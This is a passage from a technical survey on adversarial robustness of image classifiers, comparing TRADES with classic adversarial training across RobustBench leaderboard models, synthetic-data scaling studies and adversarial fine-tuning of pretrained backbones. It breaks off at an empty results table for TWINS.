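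### Fisher geometry: using KL to choose the perturbation

For a small perturbation δ, the KL divergence between the clean and adversarial predictions is approximately

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F(x)\,\delta, \qquad F(x) = \sum_k p_k\, \nabla_x \log p_k\, (\nabla_x \log p_k)^{\top}.$$

F(x) is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the prediction is in each direction of pixel space. The same approximation follows from DKL, since its squared error with α = 1 nearly equals the KL divergence when the logit gaps change only slightly.

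*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this matrix to generate training examples. Among perturbations of a fixed ℓ2 length, the one along the matrix's principal eigenvector, the direction with the largest eigenvalue, changes the prediction most. The method, SCP, finds this eigenvector and moves each pixel value up or down by ε, according to the sign of the eigenvector's corresponding entry. For a CIFAR image the matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, but an equivalent calculation needs only one row and column per class. It still requires a gradient for each class, so SCP takes a similar amount of computation to ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and about ten times more on CIFAR-100.

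A simpler version, SPP, runs an iterative attack on the sum of the cross-entropy and the KL divergence. Both methods then train with ordinary cross-entropy on the clean and perturbed images, so neither has a robustness penalty.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SCP had 82.69% clean and 70.47% robust accuracy, SPP had 81.90% and 70.15%, and TRADES had 80.72% and 64.93%. Wei and colleagues trained at 8/255 but ran AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is much milder, so these robust accuracies aren't comparable with the ℓ∞ results above. SCP and SPP differ from TRADES in both the attack and the training loss, so the source of the gain is unclear.

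One weakness of SCP is that it doesn't use the label to choose between an eigenvector and its opposite. Both are equally valid, and the approximation assigns them the same divergence, but one may lower the probability of the correct class while the other raises it. SCP also had lower robust accuracy than SPP on Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-18 (23.20% against 24.30%). Wei and colleagues attribute this partly to the 200 classes, which make the Fisher matrix harder to estimate.

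## Why the most robust CIFAR models share the TRADES loss

Researchers have proposed many replacements for TRADES since 2019, but the most robust CIFAR-10 models still use it. RobustBench ranks models under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each. None of the top fifteen entries uses classic adversarial training. Fourteen build on a network trained with TRADES and its KL penalty, and the other replaces the KL divergence with IKL.

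| Rank | Model | Clean | Robust | Loss of the robust network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | TRADES |
| 2 | Rank 1 with MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 73.10% | TRADES |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 (2024) | 93.11% | 71.59% | TRADES |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 93.27% | 71.07% | TRADES (inferred) |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% | TRADES |
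| 6 | MixedNUTS (2024) | 95.19% | 69.71% | TRADES (inferred) |
| 7 | Rank 4 with MeanSparse (2024) | 93.24% | 68.94% | TRADES (inferred) |
| 8 | Adaptive smoothing (2024) | 95.23% | 68.06% | TRADES (inferred) |
| 9 | WideResNet-28-10 (2024) | 92.16% | 67.73% | IKL |
| 10 | WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 92.44% | 67.31% | TRADES |
| 11 | WideResNet-70-16, extra real images (2021) | 92.23% | 66.56% | TRADES |
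| 12 | WideResNet-70-16, synthetic images (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% | TRADES |
| 13 | WideResNet-70-16, extra real images (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% | TRADES |
| 14 | WideResNet-A4 (2022) | 91.58% | 65.79% | TRADES |
| 15 | WideResNet-106-16, synthetic images (2021) | 88.50% | 64.58% | TRADES |

The networks at ranks 1 and 3 come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and those at ranks 5 and 10 come from Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Rank 13 comes from Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, and rank 14 from Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. All four papers name TRADES as the loss.

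The evidence for the other entries is less direct. Ranks 11, 12 and 15 come from two 2021 papers, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, and Huang and colleagues cite both as models for their own TRADES recipe. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) changed the architecture for rank 4 but kept the training method of Wang and colleagues, which implies TRADES. Ranks 6 and 8 each combine a normal network with a robust WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million synthetic images. The network at rank 5 fits that description. If both entries use it, the fifteen entries contain only eleven separately trained robust networks, from eight papers.

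No model in the top fifteen relies on TRADES alone, since all of them also trained on extra images, real or synthetic. The original 2019 TRADES network now ranks 67th, with 53.08% robust accuracy. Two places above it is a classic model by Rice and colleagues that is twice as wide and reaches 53.42%. The newest entries date from 2024, and in July 2026 Bunzel found none later, so the count describes practice from roughly 2020 to 2024.

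### Does the penalty suit unlabelled images?

The robustness penalty compares two predictions and needs no label, so TRADES seems well suited to unlabelled images. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues used it with 500,000 unlabelled photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection.

However, the clean term of TRADES does need a label. As Gowal and colleagues note, Carmon's group used a normally trained classifier's guesses as labels, as in robust self-training, and classic adversarial training can use them too. Gowal and colleagues tried both losses, and MART, on a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255. These are clean and robust accuracies, measured with a combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack:

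| Loss | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classic | 84.85% / 50.80% | 90.93% / 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% / 51.91% | 88.36% / 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% / 51.93% | 90.45% / 58.25% |

The extra images raised robust accuracy by 7.6 points with the classic loss and by 7.5 points with TRADES. If the TRADES penalty made better use of unlabelled data, TRADES should have gained more. It might still do better when many guessed labels are wrong, because a wrong label would enter only its clean term, but these results provide no evidence of that.

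### TRADES and classic training under equal conditions

In the same table, TRADES is about 1.1 points more robust than classic training, both with and without the extra images. Its clean accuracy is 2.1 points lower without them and 2.6 points lower with them. The classic figures average ten runs with a standard deviation of about 0.25 points in robust accuracy, so the robustness advantage is probably real. Gowal and colleagues stopped every run early and concluded, contrary to Rice and colleagues, that TRADES beats classic training when both are stopped early.

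The classic method can gain part of TRADES's advantage by training with a larger perturbation budget. When Gowal and colleagues raised its training budget from 8/255 to 9.6/255, and still tested at 8/255, it reached 83.60% clean and 51.81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone. That is almost as robust as TRADES and 0.9 points more accurate on clean images. With the extra images, TRADES was 0.7 points more robust than the classic method at the larger budget, but one point less accurate on clean images. TRADES did not benefit in the same way from a larger budget. So, at least on CIFAR-10 alone, much of the effect of TRADES in this comparison is a different balance between clean and robust accuracy.

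TRADES differs from classic training in both the loss and the attack, and Gowal and colleagues also separated the two. They trained each loss with each attack, using only the CIFAR-10 images:

| Attack during training | Classic loss: clean / robust | TRADES loss: clean / robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raises the cross-entropy | 84.85% / 50.80% | 83.01% / 52.76% |
| Raises the KL divergence | 88.21% / 48.53% | 82.74% / 51.91% |

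The TRADES loss gives the more robust network with either attack. It works best with the label-based attack from classic adversarial training, a combination that slightly beats standard TRADES on both measures. But with the extra images, the KL attack works better for TRADES (59.45% against 58.98%).

MART looks competitive in some of these tests, but its results depend more on the attack used. One WideResNet-70-16 trained with MART and extra images scored 71.08% under twenty-step PGD but 60.63% under the stronger attacks. Gowal and colleagues describe this as a moderate form of gradient masking, which gave them a good reason to choose TRADES for their final models.

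Pang and colleagues found an effect of similar size in matched runs for their study of training settings. On the WideResNet-34-10, TRADES led by about two points, a smaller difference than the change in weight decay made. On the wider WideResNet-34-20, with a weight decay of 0.0005 and normalisation in eval mode, TRADES reached 86.43% clean and 54.39% robust accuracy, compared with 87.62% and 53.14% for classic training. TRADES therefore gained 1.25 points in robustness and lost 1.19 in clean accuracy.

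A much larger experiment suggests that the choice of loss matters less when data are plentiful. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 models with either the classic loss or TRADES. They also varied the network size, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether they used a million synthetic images. They fitted a statistical model to predict AutoAttack accuracy from these settings, and its most important inputs were the synthetic data, the loss and the number of weights in the network. Robust accuracy varied widely with the loss and weight averaging in models trained without synthetic images, but varied less in models trained with them, where network size mattered more.

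An importance score doesn't measure how many points a loss adds. The 320 models also include many trained with one-step or two-step attacks, which none of the leading CIFAR-10 papers use, so the score may partly reflect how well each loss works with a weak attack. Still, the trend weakens the case for crediting TRADES with the leaderboard results, because all fifteen leading models use extra data.

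### Recipes passed from paper to paper

Fourteen of the fifteen entries use the TRADES loss more because these papers build on each other than because of its advantage of about one point, which comes with lower clean accuracy.

Gowal and colleagues compared the losses in 2020, chose TRADES and combined it with a large network, weight averaging and a smooth activation function. Sven Gowal and Timothy Mann then co-wrote both of the 2021 papers in the table. Wang and colleagues started from Rade's public PyTorch code, which HAT and SCORE had already used, and say their training pipeline was almost the same. Bartoldson and colleagues followed Wang and colleagues, using the same β of 5, weight decay, label smoothing and averaging rate. MeanSparse then started from already trained networks of this family.

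Writing an adversarial training pipeline from scratch is risky. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote their own, checked it against the papers and the released code, and tried to reproduce a WideResNet-70-16 from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. The paper reported 63.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, but their version reached only 59.92%, and they never found the cause. The 3.7-point gap is more than three times what TRADES gained over the classic loss in the comparison by Gowal and colleagues. A group that wants a leaderboard result therefore has a strong reason to reuse working code, which already includes TRADES.

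Replacing TRADES with classic adversarial training would also save little computation. TRADES needs one more forward pass per batch, which Debenedetti and colleagues put at about 8% more computation for a WideResNet-28-10 with ten attack steps.

### Wang and colleagues: better synthetic images

For the model at rank 5, Wang and colleagues kept the loss and nearly everything else from earlier papers but changed how they generated the extra images. The earlier papers had used DDPM, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image appears. Wang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model called EDM.

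They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Their images scored 1.82, against 3.28 for those from DDPM. The CIFAR-10 version of EDM was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, and it generates images of a requested class, so each image comes with a label. For their set of one million images, they generated five million, scored them with a normally trained classifier, and kept the top fifth of each class. For larger sets, they kept every image.

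Every training batch mixed real and generated images in a fixed proportion. With one million generated images, the best mixture was 30% real. With more than one million, each batch was 20% real. An epoch always contained 50,000 images, the size of the original training set, so adding generated images didn't make an epoch longer.

The first million generated images improved robust accuracy the most. Without any, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 54.4% at its best checkpoint, then fell to 45.3% by the end of 400 epochs because of robust overfitting, which is common in adversarial training. With 100,000 generated images the best checkpoint reached 58.9%, and with one million it reached 63.4% and accuracy no longer declined. Fifty million gave only 64.5% on the same schedule. Larger sets helped mainly when training was longer. With 20 million images and bigger batches, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs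 raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%.

The labels on generated images still affected accuracy. When Wang and colleagues generated images without specifying a class and labeled them with a classifier, clean accuracy fell from 91.12% to 89.76% and robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.45%. These images also had a slightly worse FID, so not all of the drop comes from the labels.

They set β to 5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 6 for SVHN and 8 for Tiny ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 they tested seven values with one million generated images:

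| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 92.46% | 62.32% |
| 3 | 91.83% | 63.03% |
| 4 | 91.30% | 63.11% |
| 5 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 6 | 90.77% | 63.23% |
| 7 | 90.39% | 63.29% |
| 8 | 90.25% | 63.19% |

Robust accuracy peaks at β = 5, but the results from 4 to 8 lie within 0.24 points of each other. Repeated runs at β = 5 had a standard deviation of 0.12, so the peak could be noise. Clean accuracy falls steadily as β increases. Someone who cared about both could reasonably choose 3, which loses about 0.3 points of robust accuracy compared with 5 and gains 0.7 points of clean accuracy. Going from 3 to 5 raised robust accuracy by a full point in the original ResNet-18 experiments, which used no extra data, but raises it by only a third of a point with a million synthetic images.

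The final WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs and reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. At the speed Wang and colleagues report, this training would take about two weeks on eight A100 GPUs. The same approach reached 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100.

The fairest way to judge how much the images contributed is to compare with the 2021 TRADES model of Rebuffi and colleagues, the baseline for HAT and SCORE. With the same architecture, batch size, number of epochs and number of generated images, Wang and colleagues obtained 91.43% clean and 63.96% robust accuracy, gains of 4.1 and 3.2 points. The source of the labels and some of the augmentation also differ, but both models use TRADES, so the loss can't account for the gains.

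### Bartoldson and colleagues: scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far the same recipe could go with more data and computation. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million weights, on between 5 and 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. Almost every image appeared only once in training. One of their formulas predicts the test loss from the number of weights N and the number of images D:

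$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and data. B and E depend on image quality, measured by FID. L is the TRADES loss with β = 5 on attacked test images, so the formula doesn't describe how a classic model would scale.

With good synthetic images, network size and the amount of training data should grow at about the same rate. By that standard, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images. With the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million weights instead of 267 million. It reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy, and its robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher than the larger model's. Another network, trained only on synthetic images,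 reached 93.27% and 71.7%. The record model, a WideResNet-94-16, used more computation and 300 million distinct synthetic images, and reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

The outlook for further scaling is poor. Even with perfect synthetic data, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as the record model, which took a little over 10²¹. In the fit by Debenedetti and colleagues, the gains are even smaller. Ten times the computation multiplied the best robust accuracy by only about 1.02, which would raise 60% to roughly 61.4%. However, they never used more than a million synthetic images, and Bartoldson and colleagues later did much better by increasing the data along with the network. The formula's predictions could be wrong too, since they extrapolate over nine orders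 of magnitude.

The predicted accuracy ceiling of about 90% is close to an estimate of human accuracy on attacked images. AutoAttack fooled the record model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the research team tried to classify the attacked versions. Adding the average number they got right to the 7,371 that the network got right gives 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the attacked images had become ambiguous or seemed to show a different class from their label. Without those 727, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

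The finding rests on only three raters from one team, and the calculation assumes that people would make no mistakes on the images the network classified correctly. Still, the finding casts doubt on SCORE's assumption that a perturbation within the budget never changes what a photograph shows. Attacks on this very robust network appear to change what about 7% of the test images show, and no loss can be expected to recover the original labels of those images.

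### The share that belongs to the loss

The published results can be arranged as steps from a classic network to the record model:

| Change | Clean | Robust | Gain in robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classic training, WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 images only | 84.85% | 50.80% | |
| Replace the classic loss with TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 1.1 |
| Add 500,000 unlabelled images | 88.36% | 59.45% | 7.5 |
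| Add weight averaging, a smooth activation and other settings | 89.48% | 62.76% | 3.3 |
| Enlarge the network to a WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 3.1 |
| Use 50 million synthetic images and train for longer | 93.25% | 70.69% | 4.8 |
| Use a WideResNet-94-16 and 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 3.0 |

TRADES accounts for 1.1 of the 22.9 points, about a twentieth. The gain from each step would differ somewhat if the steps came in another order, and the last two steps change several things at once. But TRADES's share would probably stay small, since it also added only about one point after the unlabelled images had been added. If that margin held at the scale of rank 5, the same network trained with classic adversarial training would have a robust accuracy near 70%, which would still have been the best result on the leaderboard when the network appeared.

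Architecture also has a larger effect than the loss in some experiments. Huang and colleagues gained about three points of robust accuracy from a new type of residual block. Peng and colleagues raised a WideResNet-70-16 from 65.02% to 66.33% by adjusting its depth, width and blocks, without changing the training method.

### MeanSparse and MixedNUTS

Four of the top eight entries rank there because of changes made after robust training. MeanSparse (Amini et al., 2024) adds an operator to a trained network. The operator replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which is meant to block small variations that an attack could exploit.

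Under standard AutoAttack, MeanSparse raised the record model's accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, the figure Bunzel uses. But the operator is flat around the average, which hides the gradient there. When attackers substituted a usable derivative for that step, a technique called BPDA, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's. For the rank 4 model, MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack lowered it to 68.94%, further below the unmodified network's score. Based on RobustBench's evidence, MeanSparse adds no robustness to either CIFAR-10 model.

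MixedNUTS (Bai et al., 2024) combines the outputs of a robust network with those of a normal one, a ResNet-152, after a nonlinear transformation that requires no further training. MixedNUTS has 1.9 points more clean accuracy and 1.0 point less robust accuracy than the network at rank 5, which appears to be its robust half. Adaptive smoothing, a related method that uses an extra network to control the mixture, gains 2.0 points of clean accuracy and loses 2.6 points of robust accuracy.

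MixedNUTS gains slightly more clean accuracy than lowering β does for the same loss of robustness. When Wang and colleagues reduced β from 5 to 2, clean accuracy rose by 1.3 points and robustness fell by 1.0 point. However, MixedNUTS has to run two networks for every prediction, and the leaderboard lists it as using external data, which the network at rank 5 did not use.

### ImageNet, where classic training is common

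TRADES doesn't dominate on ImageNet, where classic adversarial training is common, partly because of the compute required. Peng and colleagues compared architectures on ImageNet with Fast-AT, a single-step form of classic training, because longer attacks would have been too slow on such a large dataset. Even on CIFAR-10, a 400-epoch TRADES run with a large WideResNet took Debenedetti and colleagues more than 16 days on four GPUs.

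Short attacks also weaken the case for TRADES. Its additional forward pass adds 8% to the compute with ten attack steps, but about 30% with one. The KL attack is probably also less effective with only one or two steps, because its first step depends partly on random noise. And Wu and colleagues, who proposed a two-headed alternative, couldn't get TRADES to converge on ImageNet.

ImageNet also lacks a series of models that reuse earlier training recipes. The leading CIFAR-10 models inherited TRADES together with a pipeline for extra data, whereas 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel counted use no additional training data. Progress on ImageNet has come from other changes, such as the network redesign with which Peng and colleagues raised a ResNet-101 from 39.78% to 46.26% AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255. All this explains why people avoid TRADES on ImageNet, but it isn't evidence that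 classic training produces better models there when both losses get the same attack and computation.

### The remaining cost in clean accuracy

More data and greater scale have also reduced the loss of clean accuracy, but much of it remains. Bunzel compared models with identical architectures, and also compared the ten most robust models on each benchmark with the best normal model of any architecture.

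| Benchmark | Ten most robust: mean clean accuracy | Best normal model | Gap | Mean gap, same architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.65% | 99.50% | 5.85 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 93.80% | 99.50% | 5.70 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 74.87% | 96.08% | 21.21 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 77.94% | 91.00% | 13.06 | 8.52 |

The gap to the best normal model overstates how much robust training lowers clean accuracy, because the best normal models have better architectures and some were trained on enormous external datasets. The same-architecture average includes many old and weak robust models. The WideResNet-28-10 gives a closer estimate for current methods. Bunzel reports that its normal version reaches 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The robust versions by Wang and colleagues reach 92.44% and 72.58%, which is 3.6 and 8.2 points lower. The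 true drop is probably larger, since the normal networks were trained without synthetic images.

The largest robust networks have no exact normally trained match, so Bunzel compares the WideResNet-70-16 with a normally trained WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% clean accuracy. By this comparison, the rank 5 model appears to lose only 2.1 points of clean accuracy. But the WideResNet-40-8 is less accurate than the normally trained WideResNet-28-10, and a normally trained WideResNet-70-16 would very likely beat both.

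## Moving a robust model to a new task: which loss to fine-tune with

Many classification tasks have only a few thousand labelled images, too few to train a robust network from scratch. The usual alternative, transfer, is to take a network pretrained on ImageNet and replace its last layer, which scores the ImageNet classes, with a randomly initialised layer for the new task's classes. The rest of the network is called the backbone. Adversarial fine-tuning then trains on attacked copies of the new images, updating either every weight (full fine-tuning) or only the new layer (linear probing).

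Fine-tuning without attacks leaves a network with little robustness. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a normally pretrained vision transformer on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 classes, and attacked it with a budget of only 1/255. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% after 400 training steps, then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy reached about 90%.

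### A comparison of 40 backbones

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares TRADES with classic adversarial training on 40 backbones with 5 to 90 million weights. The researchers fine-tuned each backbone separately with each loss on six small datasets (aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, everyday objects and satellite images), using three protocols: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs. This gives 1,440 configurations.

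The researchers used the same training attack for both losses, ten steps that raise the cross-entropy within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, so the losses differ only in what the network learns from the attacked images. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each configuration, within a fixed amount of computing time. They then measured accuracy on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as blur and snow, and under AutoAttack with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets.

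Six datasets and five tests give 30 accuracies for each pairing of backbone and loss. The main score, the Borda score, ranks the 80 pairings by each accuracy and totals the points each pairing earns for its ranks. A second score is the sum of the 30 accuracies, so dividing it by 30 gives the mean. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best pairing was TRADES with the recent convolutional network ConvNeXt-Base, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k. Its mean accuracy was 66%, compared with 53% for the same backbone with the classic loss.

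The published ranking for this protocol gives the following totals and averages:

| Backbones | Number | TRADES has the higher Borda score | Mean accuracy, TRADES | Mean accuracy, classic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 40 | 31 | 42.1% | 33.6% |
| Large (80–90 million weights) | 19 | 17 | 48.9% | 39.3% |
| Medium (25–30 million) | 14 | 11 | 37.7% | 29.7% |
| Small (5–10 million) | 7 | 3 | 32.7% | 26.2% |
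| Convolutional | 16 | 11 | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| Hybrid | 6 | 5 | 48.3% | 32.9% |
| Attention-based | 18 | 15 | 36.0% | 28.7% |

The researchers conclude that TRADES is better overall, that its advantage grows with network size, and that it helps convolutional networks and hybrids, which combine convolution and attention layers, but makes no real difference to attention-based networks. The table supports the first two conclusions but not the contrast between convolution and attention. TRADES raises mean accuracy by 7.3 points in both groups, and it beats the classic loss on 15 of the 18 attention-based backbones.

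The researchers probably missed this because they compared group averages. Attention-based backbones differ so much that the spread hides a consistent difference between the two losses on the same backbone. If each loss were equally likely to do better on each backbone, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. Several of these backbones share an architecture, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, but it still favours TRADES.

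The result for convolutional networks depends heavily on ConvNeXt. TRADES has the higher Borda score on all 11 ConvNeXt backbones, while the classic loss has the higher score on the other five (two ResNet-50s, a RegNet, an EfficientNet and a MobileNet). Three of those five are also small, so we can't tell from the table whether size or design matters more.

The classic loss and TRADES gave almost the same robustness in a test on CIFAR-10. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, full fine-tuning of a normally pretrained vision transformer at 8/255 gave 85.04% clean and 41.16% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the classic loss, and 86.24% and 41.38% with TRADES. MART reached 44.73% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 75.91%.

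### Why the gap might be so large

In matched training from scratch on CIFAR-10, TRADES gained only one or two points of robust accuracy over the classic loss and lost some clean accuracy. The 8.5-point gap in the 40-backbone study isn't directly comparable, because two of the study's five tests involve no attack and its β of 1 favours accuracy on unattacked images. But this doesn't fully explain some of the larger differences between the two losses. One ConvNeXt-Tiny had a mean accuracy of 55% with TRADES and 30% with the classic loss, while two other ConvNeXt-Tiny backbones reached 44% and 47% with the classic loss, so some of the classic runs may have trained badly.

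Some of the same researchers later described such a failure in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025). They applied the classic loss to normally pretrained backbones and found that the attacks delayed the models' learning of the new task. With a Swin transformer at 4/255, clean validation accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft. After 50 epochs, the aircraft model's clean test accuracy was only 7.7%.

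They avoided this failure by training without attacks for the first 12 epochs and then raising the budget gradually until epoch 37. Clean accuracy on aircraft rose to 73.8%, and accuracy under a ten-step attack rose from 4.8% to 32.0%.

TRADES always includes a loss on the clean images, which might let the network learn the new task even while the attacks are too strong for it. Ngnawé and colleagues didn't test this because they used only the classic loss. In the 40-backbone study, TRADES leads by 8.9 points of mean accuracy on the 35 normally pretrained backbones and by 5.7 on the five robust ones. The smaller lead on robust backbones fits this explanation, since they withstand attacks better from the start, but much of the gap remains unexplained.

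### When robust pretraining helps

Robust backbones ranked highest when fine-tuning was restricted, taking the top four places after 5 epochs of full fine-tuning and the top three after linear probing. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best robust backbone ranked only ninth. However, the longer fine-tuning also produced much better models, with a highest mean accuracy of 66%, compared with 26% after 5 epochs and 30% after linear probing.

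The robust backbones' lower rank after 50 epochs doesn't mean that robust pretraining is worse, because all five were pretrained on the standard ImageNet, while most of the leading normal backbones were pretrained on larger datasets. The ranking also includes a normally pretrained version of each robust backbone that used only the standard ImageNet. Comparing the two versions of each of the five architectures under both losses, the robust version had the higher Borda score in five of ten cases. It scored higher under both losses with ResNet-50 and DeiT-Small, lower under both with ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-Base, and higher under only one with ConvNeXt-Base.

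Robust pretraining has a clearer advantage in accuracy under attack. With ConvNeXt-Base on aircraft, Ngnawé and colleagues' gradual schedule raised a normally pretrained backbone's clean accuracy to 78.4%, but its accuracy under attack at 4/255 was only 38.0%. A robust backbone with a fixed budget reached 78.3% clean accuracy and 62.0% under attack.

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* why robust pretraining matters so much when few weights can change. Linear probing can't alter the backbone's features, so it can't make a fragile backbone robust. With normally pretrained backbones, linear probing gave less than 5% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 at 8/255, even with adversarial training. With a robust backbone, it was the most robust of six fine-tuning methods on Caltech-256, ahead of full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10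 it did worse than the other methods, probably because the frozen features suited that dataset less well.

RoLI combines the strengths of both approaches. It first trains only the new output layer on attacked images, then starts further adversarial fine-tuning from that layer. On average over five datasets, this raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44 points compared with starting from a random output layer. Both phases use the classic loss, so the gain comes entirely from the starting point.

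### Does switching losses help?

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also recommends fine-tuning a robust backbone with a different loss from the one used in pretraining, if there is enough computing time. On five of the six datasets, the best robust-pretrained configuration had switched losses (reported binomial p = 0.041). Across all robust-pretrained configurations, however, switching made no significant difference on average (p = 0.42).

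The p-value of 0.041 appears to be wrong. Each robust backbone was fine-tuned once with each loss, so half of the configurations switched. If switching had no effect, the number of winners that switched would follow the same distribution as heads in six coin tosses:

$$\Pr(\text{5 or 6 of 6}) = \frac{6 + 1}{2^6} = 0.109.$$

The p-value of 0.109 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The reported value matches a calculation that gives a switched configuration only a 40% chance of winning, which doesn't fit the design. Even the 0.109 figure depends on treating the six datasets as independent trials, although one strong backbone could win on several of them.

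Even a much smaller p-value would not show that switching losses helps, because all five robust backbones had been pretrained with the classic loss, so a switch always meant fine-tuning with TRADES. TRADES beat the classic loss on four of these five backbones (80%) and on 27 of the 35 normally pretrained ones (77%). The robust backbones may therefore have done better because they were fine-tuned with TRADES, not because the loss changed. Separating the two effects would require backbones pretrained with TRADES as well, each fine-tuned with both losses. If switching itself helps, those backbones should do better with the classic loss.

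An earlier experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TWINS*, also gives little support to switching. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at 4/255 and released with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020). Compared with the classic loss, TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100, but lowered it by 0.3 to 0.6 points on Caltech-256 and the bird and dog datasets. It also lowered clean accuracy on all five datasets, by almost seven points on CIFAR-100 and birds. In the 40-backbone study, the robust ResNet-50 was also the only robust backbone that scored higher with the classic loss.

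### TWINS: keeping the pretraining statistics

Liu and colleagues wanted fine-tuning to preserve more of the backbone's robustness. They first tried penalising changes in the backbone's features and continuing to train on some of the pretraining data. Neither method improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 or Caltech-256, perhaps because both restricted learning of the new task too much.

TWINS instead preserves the means and standard deviations in the batch normalisation layers, which normal fine-tuning would take from each batch of new images. It runs two versions of the network that share all their weights. The adaptive version normalises with the current batch, while the frozen version uses the means and standard deviations stored during robust pretraining. Each training step works as follows:

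1. Attack the adaptive version to produce adversarial images.
2. Send half of them through the adaptive version and half through the frozen one.
3. Add the two losses, with a weight λ on the frozen version's loss, and update the shared weights.

With the classic loss, the objective for one batch is

$$\sum_{i \in \text{first half}} \text{CE}\big(p_a(x'_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{second half}} \text{CE}\big(p_f(x'_i), y_i\big),$$

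where p_a and p_f are the predictions of the adaptive and frozen versions. Only the adaptive version is needed after training. The same construction works with TRADES in place of the cross-entropy. Unlike AR-AT, TWINS with the classic loss sends adversarial images through both sets of normalisation layers.

The pretraining statistics carry useful information, because both clean and robust accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues replaced them with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1. But this altered version still beat classic fine-tuning on some datasets, so they looked for a second cause and found it in the size of the gradients. With ordinary batch normalisation, multiplying a layer's weights by a constant doesn't change its output, so the gradient can grow simply because weight decay has shrunk the weights. Fixed statistics remove this effect. TWINS had larger gradients than classic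 fine-tuning, with less relative variation in most epochs, and moved away from its starting weights faster.

These are the clean and AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255 for the robust ResNet-50:

| Dataset | Classic | TWINS, classic loss | TRADES | TWINS, TRADES loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
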